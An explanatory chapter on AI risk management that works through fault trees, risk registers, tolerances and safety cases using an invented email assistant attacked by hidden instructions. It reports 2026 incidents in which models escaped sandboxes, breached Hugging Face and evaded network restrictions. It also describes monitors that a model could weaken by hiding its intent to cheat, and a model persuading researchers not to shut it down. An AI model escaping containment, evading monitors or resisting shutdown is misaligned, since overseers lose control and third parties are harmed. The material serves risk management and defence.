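The entry "hidden instructions" is too vague to test or control. The team needs a risk scenario, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. Risk modelling means building these chains and studying where they could be interrupted.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, an email assistant follows a stranger's hidden instruction only if the filter misses the instruction and the model follows it. The model would follow the instructions in 50 of every 1,000 hostile emails, and the filter misses one in ten of those 50, so five attacks succeed.

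This calculation depends on how the company measured the filter. Suppose it had tested the filter on all 1,000 hostile emails and found that it missed 100. Multiplying the two failure rates would still give five. But the most cleverly written emails may fool both the model and the filter. If the 100 misses included all 50 emails that the model would obey, the true number would be 50. Fault trees often go wrong this way because people treat failures with a common cause as independent.

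An event tree starts when the assistant obeys and works forwards. It branches on whether the system holds back a message that contains bank details, and on whether the user notices the message and cancels it. Each branch leads to a different outcome. Companies often combine the two methods by using fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The left side also shows controls that prevent the event, such as the filter, and the right side shows controls that limit the damage, such as a ten-minute delay during which the user can recall a message. If the right side has no controls, the company has no plan for limiting the damage if the filter fails.

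The fishbone diagram is simpler. The team writes the event at the head of the fish, draws a bone for each category of cause, and keeps asking "why?" In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the event is an AI system producing toxic content, and the causes include toxic training data and users who get around the model's safety training. A team that forgets a category will probably miss every cause in it.

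Koessler and Schuett point out that fault and event trees reduce complicated causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. Like the trees, the fishbone can't show feedback. For example, if the filter works well for six months, users may stop reading messages before sending them. The filter's success then weakens another control, the users' own checking, and a tree has no natural way to show this.

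### The risk register

A risk register is the list a company maintains of its known risks, with an owner, a rating and controls for each. Ziosi and colleagues add that it should document how the company identified the risks, the scope and assumptions behind the search, and every change over time. An auditor can then tell whether the company rejected a missing risk or never considered it.

These are three rows from the email company's register, without the ratings and controls:

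| Risk | Cause | Harm | How found | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions hidden in a message | The assistant treats text in a stranger's email as a request from the user | A criminal receives the user's bank statements | Published catalogue of attacks | Head of the email product | 15 January 2027 |
| Exposure of the data of people who never used the service | The assistant reads letters from friends and clients, and the company's logs keep copies | Strangers learn of an illness that the writer told only one person about | Grid of permissions and people affected | Head of data infrastructure | 1 March 2027 |
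| Mistaken deletion | The assistant takes an important letter for junk while clearing old mail | The user misses a court date | Open-ended red teaming | Engineering lead for mailbox functions | 1 February 2027 |

The head of data infrastructure owns the second row because she controls the logs and can delete the copies. Hostile instructions get the earliest review date because attackers change their methods. Changes to the assistant should also prompt a review. If it gains access to bank accounts on 16 January, for example, all three owners should reopen their rows that day.

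Some important risks are hard to measure, but Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track them anyway. A risk register should therefore allow "not yet measurable" as a rating. If it requires a number, staff will either invent one or leave the risk out.

Listing risks in separate rows can also hide how they combine. A hostile email could contain instructions for the assistant to delete the bank's fraud warning, which would combine the risks in the first and third rows. As one remedy, Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events and looks for loops and for events that affect many others.

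### Risks before release

Much of this work can start before there is a product. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment, and 94 per cent that they should also do so before training. Before training, a company can still change its plans at little expense. It could show experts the planned data and computing power, ask them which dangerous abilities might emerge, and alter the training or prepare safeguards. The company should also check whether anyone has tampered with the data during training.

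Testing carries risks of its own. In 2026, models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Koessler and Schuett suggest using a fishbone diagram to plan tests of models that can act on their own. Questions to consider include whether the model could persuade a researcher not to shut it down, and whether there are times when nobody is watching it, such as a change of shift.

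A developer's own staff may give an unreleased model access to the company's code and computers, with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. This internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also describe how they review their assessments and mitigations before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

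The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another "reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

This duty lets officials learn something about models that the public can't see. How much they learn depends largely on the developer. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for its disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Officials will learn little from the summaries of a company that makes shallow assessments. The duty also doesn't cover ordinary accidents, such as an internal agent deleting a colleague's files.

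### What the EU code requires

To identify systemic risks, signatories to the EU code must first list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider general research, incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and information from the European AI Office. They must then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

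To these they must add four risks, whatever their own analysis shows:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Under the code, companies must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could occur. They can decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as the scenarios are "appropriate".

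A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Mistaken deletion would almost certainly fail this test, since a much weaker model can delete the wrong letter. Hostile instructions are a less certain case, because an attack that spread through millions of inboxes could have a very large impact. The code includes privacy among the examples that companies must draw on when they compile their list, but the privacy risk in the email company's second row would still have to pass the same test. All three risks belong in the internal register, whether or not they count as systemic.

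CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must go through the whole process around major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Between these decisions, the code requires lighter tests at points the company chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or the model gains new tools. If a company chose only points based on computing power, these tests would miss the email assistant's new access to bank accounts.

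### Unresolved problems

Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in identifying risks. They attribute only one to poor implementation, namely the neglect of affordances, deployment settings and the way people interact with AI. Companies could start on that one now by searching for risks again each time they give a system a new permission.

Two other problems arise because frontier AI doesn't fit older methods of finding risks. Existing techniques handle complex interactions and unknown risks poorly, and incident records can't reveal events that have never happened. Scenario analysis helps a little with both problems, but nobody can check a scenario against incident records until something similar happens.

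Experts also disagree about how to describe the effectiveness of controls at this stage. Many controls for frontier AI are too new to have a long record of use. An engineer who enters "filter installed" in the register may lead readers to think the company has dealt with the risk, when she knows only that the filter exists.

Developers often assess a model early, but many of its harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. The developer may not have anticipated a use such as an email assistant, and the company that builds the assistant may know little about how the model was trained.

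### Whether a short list crowds out unfamiliar risks

Most published frameworks concentrate on a few fixed categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers and gave most of them near-zero scores for commitments to find unknown risks. Companies may search more widely than they promise to, so the low scores are only indirect evidence that they neglect unknown risks.

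The EU code could add to the problem. The open-ended testing it requires is part of analysing systemic risks that a company has already identified. A tester studying cyberattacks may notice that the model encourages lonely users to cut off their friends, but have no instructions to follow it up. The code also lets companies use such tests at every stage of risk assessment, including identification, so the company could still add the finding to its list of risks if somebody passed it on.

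There is a good case for keeping the list short, because proper tests take time and specialist staff. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and it calls for specialists in each risk and usually for outside evaluators as well. Adding ten more categories would spread the same small group of people across more tests, probably making all of them shallower. The familiar categories also include irreversible harms that could kill very large numbers of people. Regulators can check four promises more easily than forty, and a long list lets a company look thorough while it neglects the worst dangers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter want the European Commission to confine its duties to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

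Lists of risks go out of date. Koessler and Schuett describe a 2018 classification of global catastrophic risks that mentioned AI only in connection with weapons. When they applied the same categories to AI again, they found other possible risks, such as the collapse of food supplies that had come to rely entirely on AI systems.

The strongest arguments for a short list concern expensive testing, and noticing a new risk takes far less work than testing for it thoroughly. A developer could keep four or five heavily tested categories, reserve a fixed share of its red team's time for everything else, and decide in advance what evidence would move a risk from the register to the short list. The share needs to be fixed because open-ended work is the easiest to cut before a launch. Nobody has promised a result by a certain date or will notice straight away if the team finds nothing.

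## How much risk is accepted and how it is measured

The three risks in the email company's register have owners and review dates but no ratings, and a rating means little until somebody decides how much risk is too much. The company has one limit, ten successful attacks per 1,000 hostile emails, but that limit doesn't depend on how many hostile emails arrive. If criminals send ten times as many and the same share succeed, ten times as many users lose their bank statements and the company is still within its limit.

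### Tolerance and the two kinds of indicator

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) connects a limit on harm to things engineers can measure. A company first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario in words and attach a probability to it. One example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

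No test measures that chance directly, so the company chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how large a risk is. For a frontier developer, the main indicator is usually a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Other indicators, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models, come from outside the company.

Key control indicators measure how well controls work. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring protection against model theft by graded security levels, and protection against misuse by the number of interactions each month in which users get around the safeguards. Once a model is capable of serious harm, they also want positive evidence that it won't cause any, though they noted in early 2025 that no method could yet give strong assurance of this.

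Under an if-then rule, when a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a matching control indicator must reach its own. In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a specified level of security to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent a year. A company that can't meet the control threshold must pause development until it can.

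The 60 per cent figure needs a justification. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. A test made of those tasks would give the developer some information about the risk of crime, which an ordinary benchmark score does not. The researchers admit that such links between capability and harm are still difficult to establish.

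### How strong the email assistant's controls must be

The email assistant is an easier case because its developer can count most of the quantities it needs. The figures are again invented. The assistant carries out 2,000,000 tasks a month, and 1 in 10,000 involves a message with hostile instructions, so there are 200 attempts a month. The attackers reword their emails and try again, as the risk team's testers did. Without controls, 20 per cent of attempts would succeed, each disclosing one user's private information, for a total of 40 disclosures a month. The board will tolerate an average of one disclosure a month.

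If *c* is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the controls stop, then:

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.20 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 1

40 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 1

*c* ≥ 1 − 1/40 = 0.975

Of the 200 attempts each month, 160 would fail anyway. The controls must stop at least 97.5 per cent of the other 40 to stay within the tolerance of one disclosure a month. A filter that stops 90 per cent of those 40 allows four disclosures. Yet its supplier could truthfully report that 98 per cent of all attempts failed, which appears to meet the 97.5 per cent requirement.

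The restricted version that the directors approved, in which users must press send, let through six attacks per 1,000. At 200 attempts a month, that is 1.2 disclosures a month, which was well within the old limit but slightly exceeds the new one.

The required strength depends on how many attempts there are:

| Hostile attempts a month | Disclosures without controls | Share of these the controls must stop |
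|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | None |
| 50 | 10 | 90% |
| 200 | 40 | 97.5% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 99.75% |

If attempts become ten times as common, the controls must stop 99.75 per cent of them instead of 97.5 per cent, which means missing at most 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 40. Controls that only just met the old requirement would let through ten disclosures a month. The number of attempts is therefore a key risk indicator, and each row of the table works as an if-then rule.

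The company can also work backwards, because, as Campos and colleagues point out, any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the best available filter stops 90 per cent of attempts, the company can accept up to 50 attempts a month. It could launch to a quarter of its users and stay within its tolerance, provided attackers don't concentrate in that quarter.

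Other failures also count towards the tolerance, which Campos and colleagues compare to a budget that a company divides among its risks. If the board allots half of its tolerance of one disclosure a month to messages that go to the wrong David, the controls on hostile instructions must stop 98.75 per cent of them. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and rarely explain how to add them up. A developer could therefore accept several risks individually even though their total is unacceptable.

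### Safety margins and rare large losses

Suppose testers send 400 emails that would succeed without controls, and ten get through. The controls stopped 97.5 per cent, but with a sample that size the true failure rate could plausibly be 4 per cent, or 1.6 disclosures a month. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers, and the assistant may gain new abilities after the test.

A safety margin is the gap a company leaves between its estimate of a risk and its limit, to allow for errors. The EU code requires a margin that covers changes in the source of the risk, weaknesses in the assessment, and controls that people circumvent or switch off. If the email company plans for twice as many attempts and aims for half its tolerance, its controls must stop about 99.4 per cent of attempts. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave out such margins.

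A company can also leave a safety margin without using a number, by acting before a risk is confirmed. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The assessment was preliminary, but the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

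Averages create a different problem because they can hide the risk of a rare, large disclosure. For example, one email product might disclose one user's information every month. Another might usually disclose nothing, but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an attack that spreads between mailboxes and exposes 1,000 users. Both average one disclosure a month, so both meet the board's tolerance. After two years, the second product would probably still have disclosed nothing.

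Ziosi and colleagues briefly mention two of the measures that financial firms use for this. Value at risk, set at 99 per cent, is the loss that a company should exceed in no more than one month in 100. It is one disclosure for the first product and zero for the second, so the more dangerous product looks safer. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of months. It is also one disclosure for the first product, but 100 for the second.

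The board could address this by adding a second limit, such as a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that a single incident exposes 1,000 users. The second product's risk would be about twelve times that limit. The original limit also needs a clear definition. If disclosures happen independently and average one a month, about a quarter of months will have two or more, so staff need to know that one such month doesn't prove the limit has been exceeded.

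### Numbers, capability thresholds and verbal scales

Some older industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable.

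The regulator sets the aviation limit. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratic process, and that until they do, developers should state their own and consult the public. Public input matters because some of the risk falls on people who have no say in how much the company accepts, such as the friend who wrote to a user of the email assistant about her cancer treatment.

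Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers and found that none had stated a risk tolerance that combines probability with severity. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining tolerance. Some companies have defined severity without giving a probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's 2025 framework set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. A developer could accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster without contradicting its definition.

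Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

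Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test for them before anyone gets hurt, but capability is only a proxy for risk. If attacks on the email assistant became ten times as common, the model's abilities wouldn't change, so the extra disclosures wouldn't trigger any capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve developers had almost no commitments to monitor such outside changes.

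Developers have also defined the conditions that trigger safeguards more carefully than the safeguards themselves. None of the twelve developers gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for attempts to get around them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, but it committed to halting further development until it had.

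OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 18 August 2026). The company presented the changes as a tightening of standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A rewrite could supply missing standards, but it also lets a company move a threshold just as its models reach it, so outsiders should compare the old and new texts closely.

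Verbal scales are the least precise kind of limit. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either "heightened" or "severe". OpenAI's test for releasing a High model is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Words can cover harms that are hard to count, such as discrimination, and a small team may well agree on what they mean. But the head of the email product and the risk team could disagree in good faith about whether four disclosures a month is a low risk. The company can reduce this problem with little effort by defining each word in writing, for example that "severe" covers any incident that exposes more than 1,000 users.

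### Whether probabilities for unprecedented events mean anything

The email company can check its estimates against next month's records, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Critics of quantification argue that a probability for such an event is a guess that looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control over a model.

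The objection is strong. Suppose experts divide the path from a model's advice to a working weapon into five steps, all of which must succeed. They estimate that each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of success in a given year. Multiplying the five steps together gives a risk between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 400, so the highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest. A manager who wants to launch the model can choose figures near the bottom of each range and report a very small risk while staying within the experts' estimates.

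Campos and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, set by its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders can't tell what it is. If directors release a model that has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster each year, they have accepted that chance, whether or not anyone calculated it. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards.

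This reply is right about tolerances but does not answer the objection to the estimates. A board can set a tolerance without any data because it is deciding what risk is acceptable, but an estimate is a claim about the world and can be badly wrong. The critics could therefore accept a numerical tolerance and still distrust every figure that a company compares with it.

A tolerance can be useful even if nobody can tell whether the company is within it, because a wide range of estimates can still settle some decisions. Suppose the company will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of the weapon scenario each year, and the experts' estimates range from far below that to more than twice as high. The company can't claim to be within its tolerance, so it has to strengthen its controls or gather better evidence about the most uncertain steps. If it publishes the steps and the reasons for each range, outsiders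 can dispute particular assumptions.

Requiring the top of the range to fall below the limit will sometimes delay a safe model. This would usually be too strict for a product that may send an email to the wrong person, since the company can correct its estimate as it goes along. The requirement is easier to justify for a harm that could kill thousands of people before anyone learns that the estimate was wrong.

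### Risk measured against competitors

Some companies judge a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 changes meant the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced, allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor released a comparable model without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

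A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, a company that holds back its own may prevent very little harm and lose customers to that rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The argument works best for misuse, because a criminal can switch to another model. It works badly for harm that a product does to its own users. If an email assistant leaks four people's bank statements a month, those people are harmed just as much even if a rival's assistant leaks the same number.

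Even for misuse, small additions to risk accumulate. If each new release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already available, the tenth release could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline model. Each company could still truthfully claim that it added little. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

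For its High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release doesn't change the comparison. But according to the news site The Decoder, the company can still adjust its safeguard requirements when another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase. To check that condition, OpenAI would need to estimate overall risk before and after its own release. Judging risk relative to competitors was supposed to make that kind of absolute measure unnecessary.

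## How controls are chosen, tested and relied on

The email company's filter still lets through four disclosures a month, and its board will tolerate only one. In a trial, asking users to press send reduced that to 1.2, which is still above the board's limit. The company needs a better control, evidence that it works and someone to maintain it. As before, the company and its figures are invented.

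### Choosing a response

A company can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The email company would avoid this one by limiting its assistant to summarising mail, since the assistant then couldn't send anyone a bank statement. It would reduce the risk by improving the confirmation step. Insurance would transfer only the company's costs. The board could accept four disclosures a month only by abandoning its own limit. The company will probably reduce the risk until it is within tolerance and accept what remains.

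Avoidance is often the most realistic response to the gravest risks. Campos and colleagues point out that few controls exist for these risks, so model capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

When companies do reduce a risk, safety engineers usually prefer a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, then instructions and warnings, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A safe design is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore warnings. For the email assistant, withholding access to bank statements would come first, the filter second and a warning on the help page last.

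Frontier models don't fit well with the traditional order of controls, which ranks safe design above monitoring and filters. The closest equivalent to safe design is filtering the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can work for complex subjects in science and engineering, but less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also train a model to suppress an ability it already has, but determined users can often recover it. Developers therefore rely heavily on monitoring and filters around the model.

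### From proposal to retirement

The email company decides to redesign the confirmation step so that users see the recipient and attachments before they press send. It keeps this record:

| Stage | Entry for the confirmation step |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Show the recipient and attachments before each message leaves. Alternatives: wait six weeks for a better filter, or remove the send function |
| Owner | Engineering lead for outgoing mail |
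| Deadline | 1 February 2027 |
| Target | Users stop at least 75 per cent of the harmful messages that get past the filter |
| Test before release | Volunteers see 40 harmful drafts among ordinary ones and stop 32 of them, or 80 per cent |
| Monitoring | Harmless test messages each month, to measure how many users approve without reading |
| Removal or replacement | Only after the central risk team recalculates the disclosures that would remain |

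Four harmful messages get past the filter each month, so the target is for users to stop at least three of them, which keeps the risk within the tolerance. The control's owner is responsible for meeting that target, while the head of the email product remains responsible for the overall risk.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the record also include the alternatives a company considered and the reasons for its choice. Without this information, a new manager might spend months on an idea that the team has already ruled out. Campos and colleagues add that the plan for each risk should cover deadlines, responsibilities and resources. They want most of the work on controls to begin before the final training run because some controls, especially strong protection against model theft, take a long time to build.

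Companies can easily neglect a control once it has passed its first test. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on their commitments to check that safeguards remain effective. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43 per cent, and six companies scored 10 per cent or less.

Removing a control needs as much care as adding one. Suppose a new filter stops 95 per cent of disclosures, and the product head asks to drop the confirmation step because it annoys customers. Although the new filter is twice as good as the old one, it would still let through two disclosures a month on its own, so the confirmation step has to stay.

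### Containment

Campos and colleagues divide controls for frontier models into containment measures, deployment measures and assurance processes. Containment measures limit who can access a model and, if the model can act on its own, what it can access. Examples include isolated storage for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and programmes to detect disloyal staff.

OpenAI rebuilt its containment after July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes, closed environments with few privileges, and uses virtual machines to separate them further from the underlying computers. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of this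 containment.

Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

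OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The control room shortens only the time between the order and the stop, so it would have saved little if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding whether to stop the run. A policy should therefore also specify who can give the order overnight.

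### Deployment measures

Deployment measures reduce harm from the use of a model. They include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring usage, and limiting who gets access.

OpenAI built a set of protections for GPT-6 Astra, which meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It kept them for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI says that Terra held up well in tests with hidden instructions, the kind of attack that threatens an email assistant. A company that wanted to build on Terra would need to know how often these attacks succeeded, including when attackers kept trying.

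OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of the same kind of attack, and of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Outside testing is less reassuring. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The total leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it is good evidence that those companies couldn't rely on a model's own resistance to attack.

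The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, in 29.2 per cent of test runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour. Like the email company's 40 disclosures without controls, the 29.2 per cent figure measures the problem that safeguards have to address. A separate test is needed to measure how much the safeguards reduce it.

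### Assurance and safety cases

Assurance processes are meant to provide positive evidence of safety. The best-known form is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

A safety case for the email assistant would claim that it causes at most one disclosure a month. The argument is that 40 attacks would succeed without controls, the filter stops 90 per cent of them, and users stop 80 per cent of the rest:

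40 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.8

The test results are the evidence for the case, which also has to state its assumptions, for example that attackers make no more than 200 attempts a month and that users are as careful at work as the volunteers were in the test. A sceptical director can then challenge a particular assumption.

Safety cases for frontier models usually rely on three kinds of argument, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer can argue that the model can't do the harmful thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), or that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Inability is the simplest to test, but that argument stops working as a developer's models improve. OpenAI can't use it for the cyberattacks that define its Critical level, because the company has already concluded that Astra is capable of them.

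In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed safety cases among its new processes.

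Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and they become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so a long, well-organised one may give directors false confidence. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a developer that abandoned the method would still make the same assumptions without writing them down. The greater practical danger is that developers write their own cases and have an incentive to find them convincing. Somebody with access to the model and no stake in the launch should try to refute each case.

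Safety cases also need to be updated when the evidence changes. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind promised in an earlier version of its framework that safety cases "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In the next version, it said only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Published commitments are strongest for containment and weakest for assurance. Stelling and colleagues' highest scores were 74 per cent for containment measures, 40 per cent for deployment measures and 30 per cent for assurance. They suggest containment scores higher than deployment because security teams can borrow established methods from cybersecurity.

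### Layers that fail together

Companies often combine several imperfect controls so that one catches what another misses. The email assistant's safety case depends on this, and its arithmetic is correct. Yet after launch, the monthly tests show that users approve half of the harmful messages that get past the filter:

40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2

Two disclosures a month is twice the tolerance, although the volunteers really did stop 80 per cent of harmful drafts. The company had tested the confirmation step on all 40 drafts, including those that the filter would have blocked. When it looks at the results again, it finds this:

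| Harmful drafts | Number | Stopped by users | Approved by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter would have blocked the original email | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| The filter would have missed the original email | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 8 |

A phishing email that gets past the filter tends to read like ordinary business mail, so users are likely to miss it too. The filter removes the emails that users would have caught anyway. The success rates of the two controls can therefore be combined into an overall rate only if users were tested on emails that had passed the filter.

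Frequent confirmation requests also make users less careful. If half of the assistant's 2,000,000 monthly tasks end in a message, users see a million confirmation screens a month, four of them for harmful messages. Almost nobody will ever see one of those four, so people learn to press send without checking. The company could ask for confirmation only when a message has an attachment or goes to a new recipient, which would make each request more noticeable.

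The company could also add a control with a different weakness, such as a fixed rule that holds back any message containing account numbers. The rule doesn't depend on whether the email looks suspicious or the user is paying attention. If it stopped 60 per cent of the two remaining disclosures, 0.8 would be left. The company should measure the actual reduction by testing all three controls together.

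OpenAI's September incident shows the benefit of having different layers of control, since monitoring caught a model that had got past the network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring also has several layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full record. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. That omission could weaken several of these checks at once.

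OpenAI tested this monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A new kind of attack would be a harder test, because OpenAI already knew about this one when it improved the system, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin put at about 20 per cent.

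### When a control is not ready

If the email company had discovered before launch that users approve half of the harmful messages, a good policy would already have given it three options.

The company can delay the launch until the controls pass. The policy should specify who can order a delay and what evidence ends it. Otherwise people will keep arguing about whether the team has waited long enough.

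The company can also release a restricted version, for example to fewer users or with fewer permissions. The assistant might be allowed to write only to people the user has written to before, which would prevent it from contacting most strangers. Such a restriction is also a control, so the company has to test it. Ziosi and colleagues say that if the risk remains unacceptable, the developer should add more controls, halt deployment or recall a model already in use.

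The last option is an authorised exception, in which the company launches above its limit for a fixed period. Only the board should be able to grant an exception, because it set the limit. The exception should state the reason, the temporary safeguards, the highest risk allowed and an expiry date. On that date the send function should switch off automatically unless the directors decide otherwise. A 30-day exception at two disclosures a month adds one extra disclosure on average, but renewing it monthly for a year would add 12, so directors should see the running total before each renewal.

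If exceptions were banned, managers under pressure to launch could weaken the test or mark an unfinished control as complete, and neither would leave an honest record. For a product like the email assistant, a visible exception is better than either of these, but it is much harder to defend when the possible harm is irreversible. A company can also drop even a firm promise to stop by revising its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its promise to pause unilaterally.

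### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

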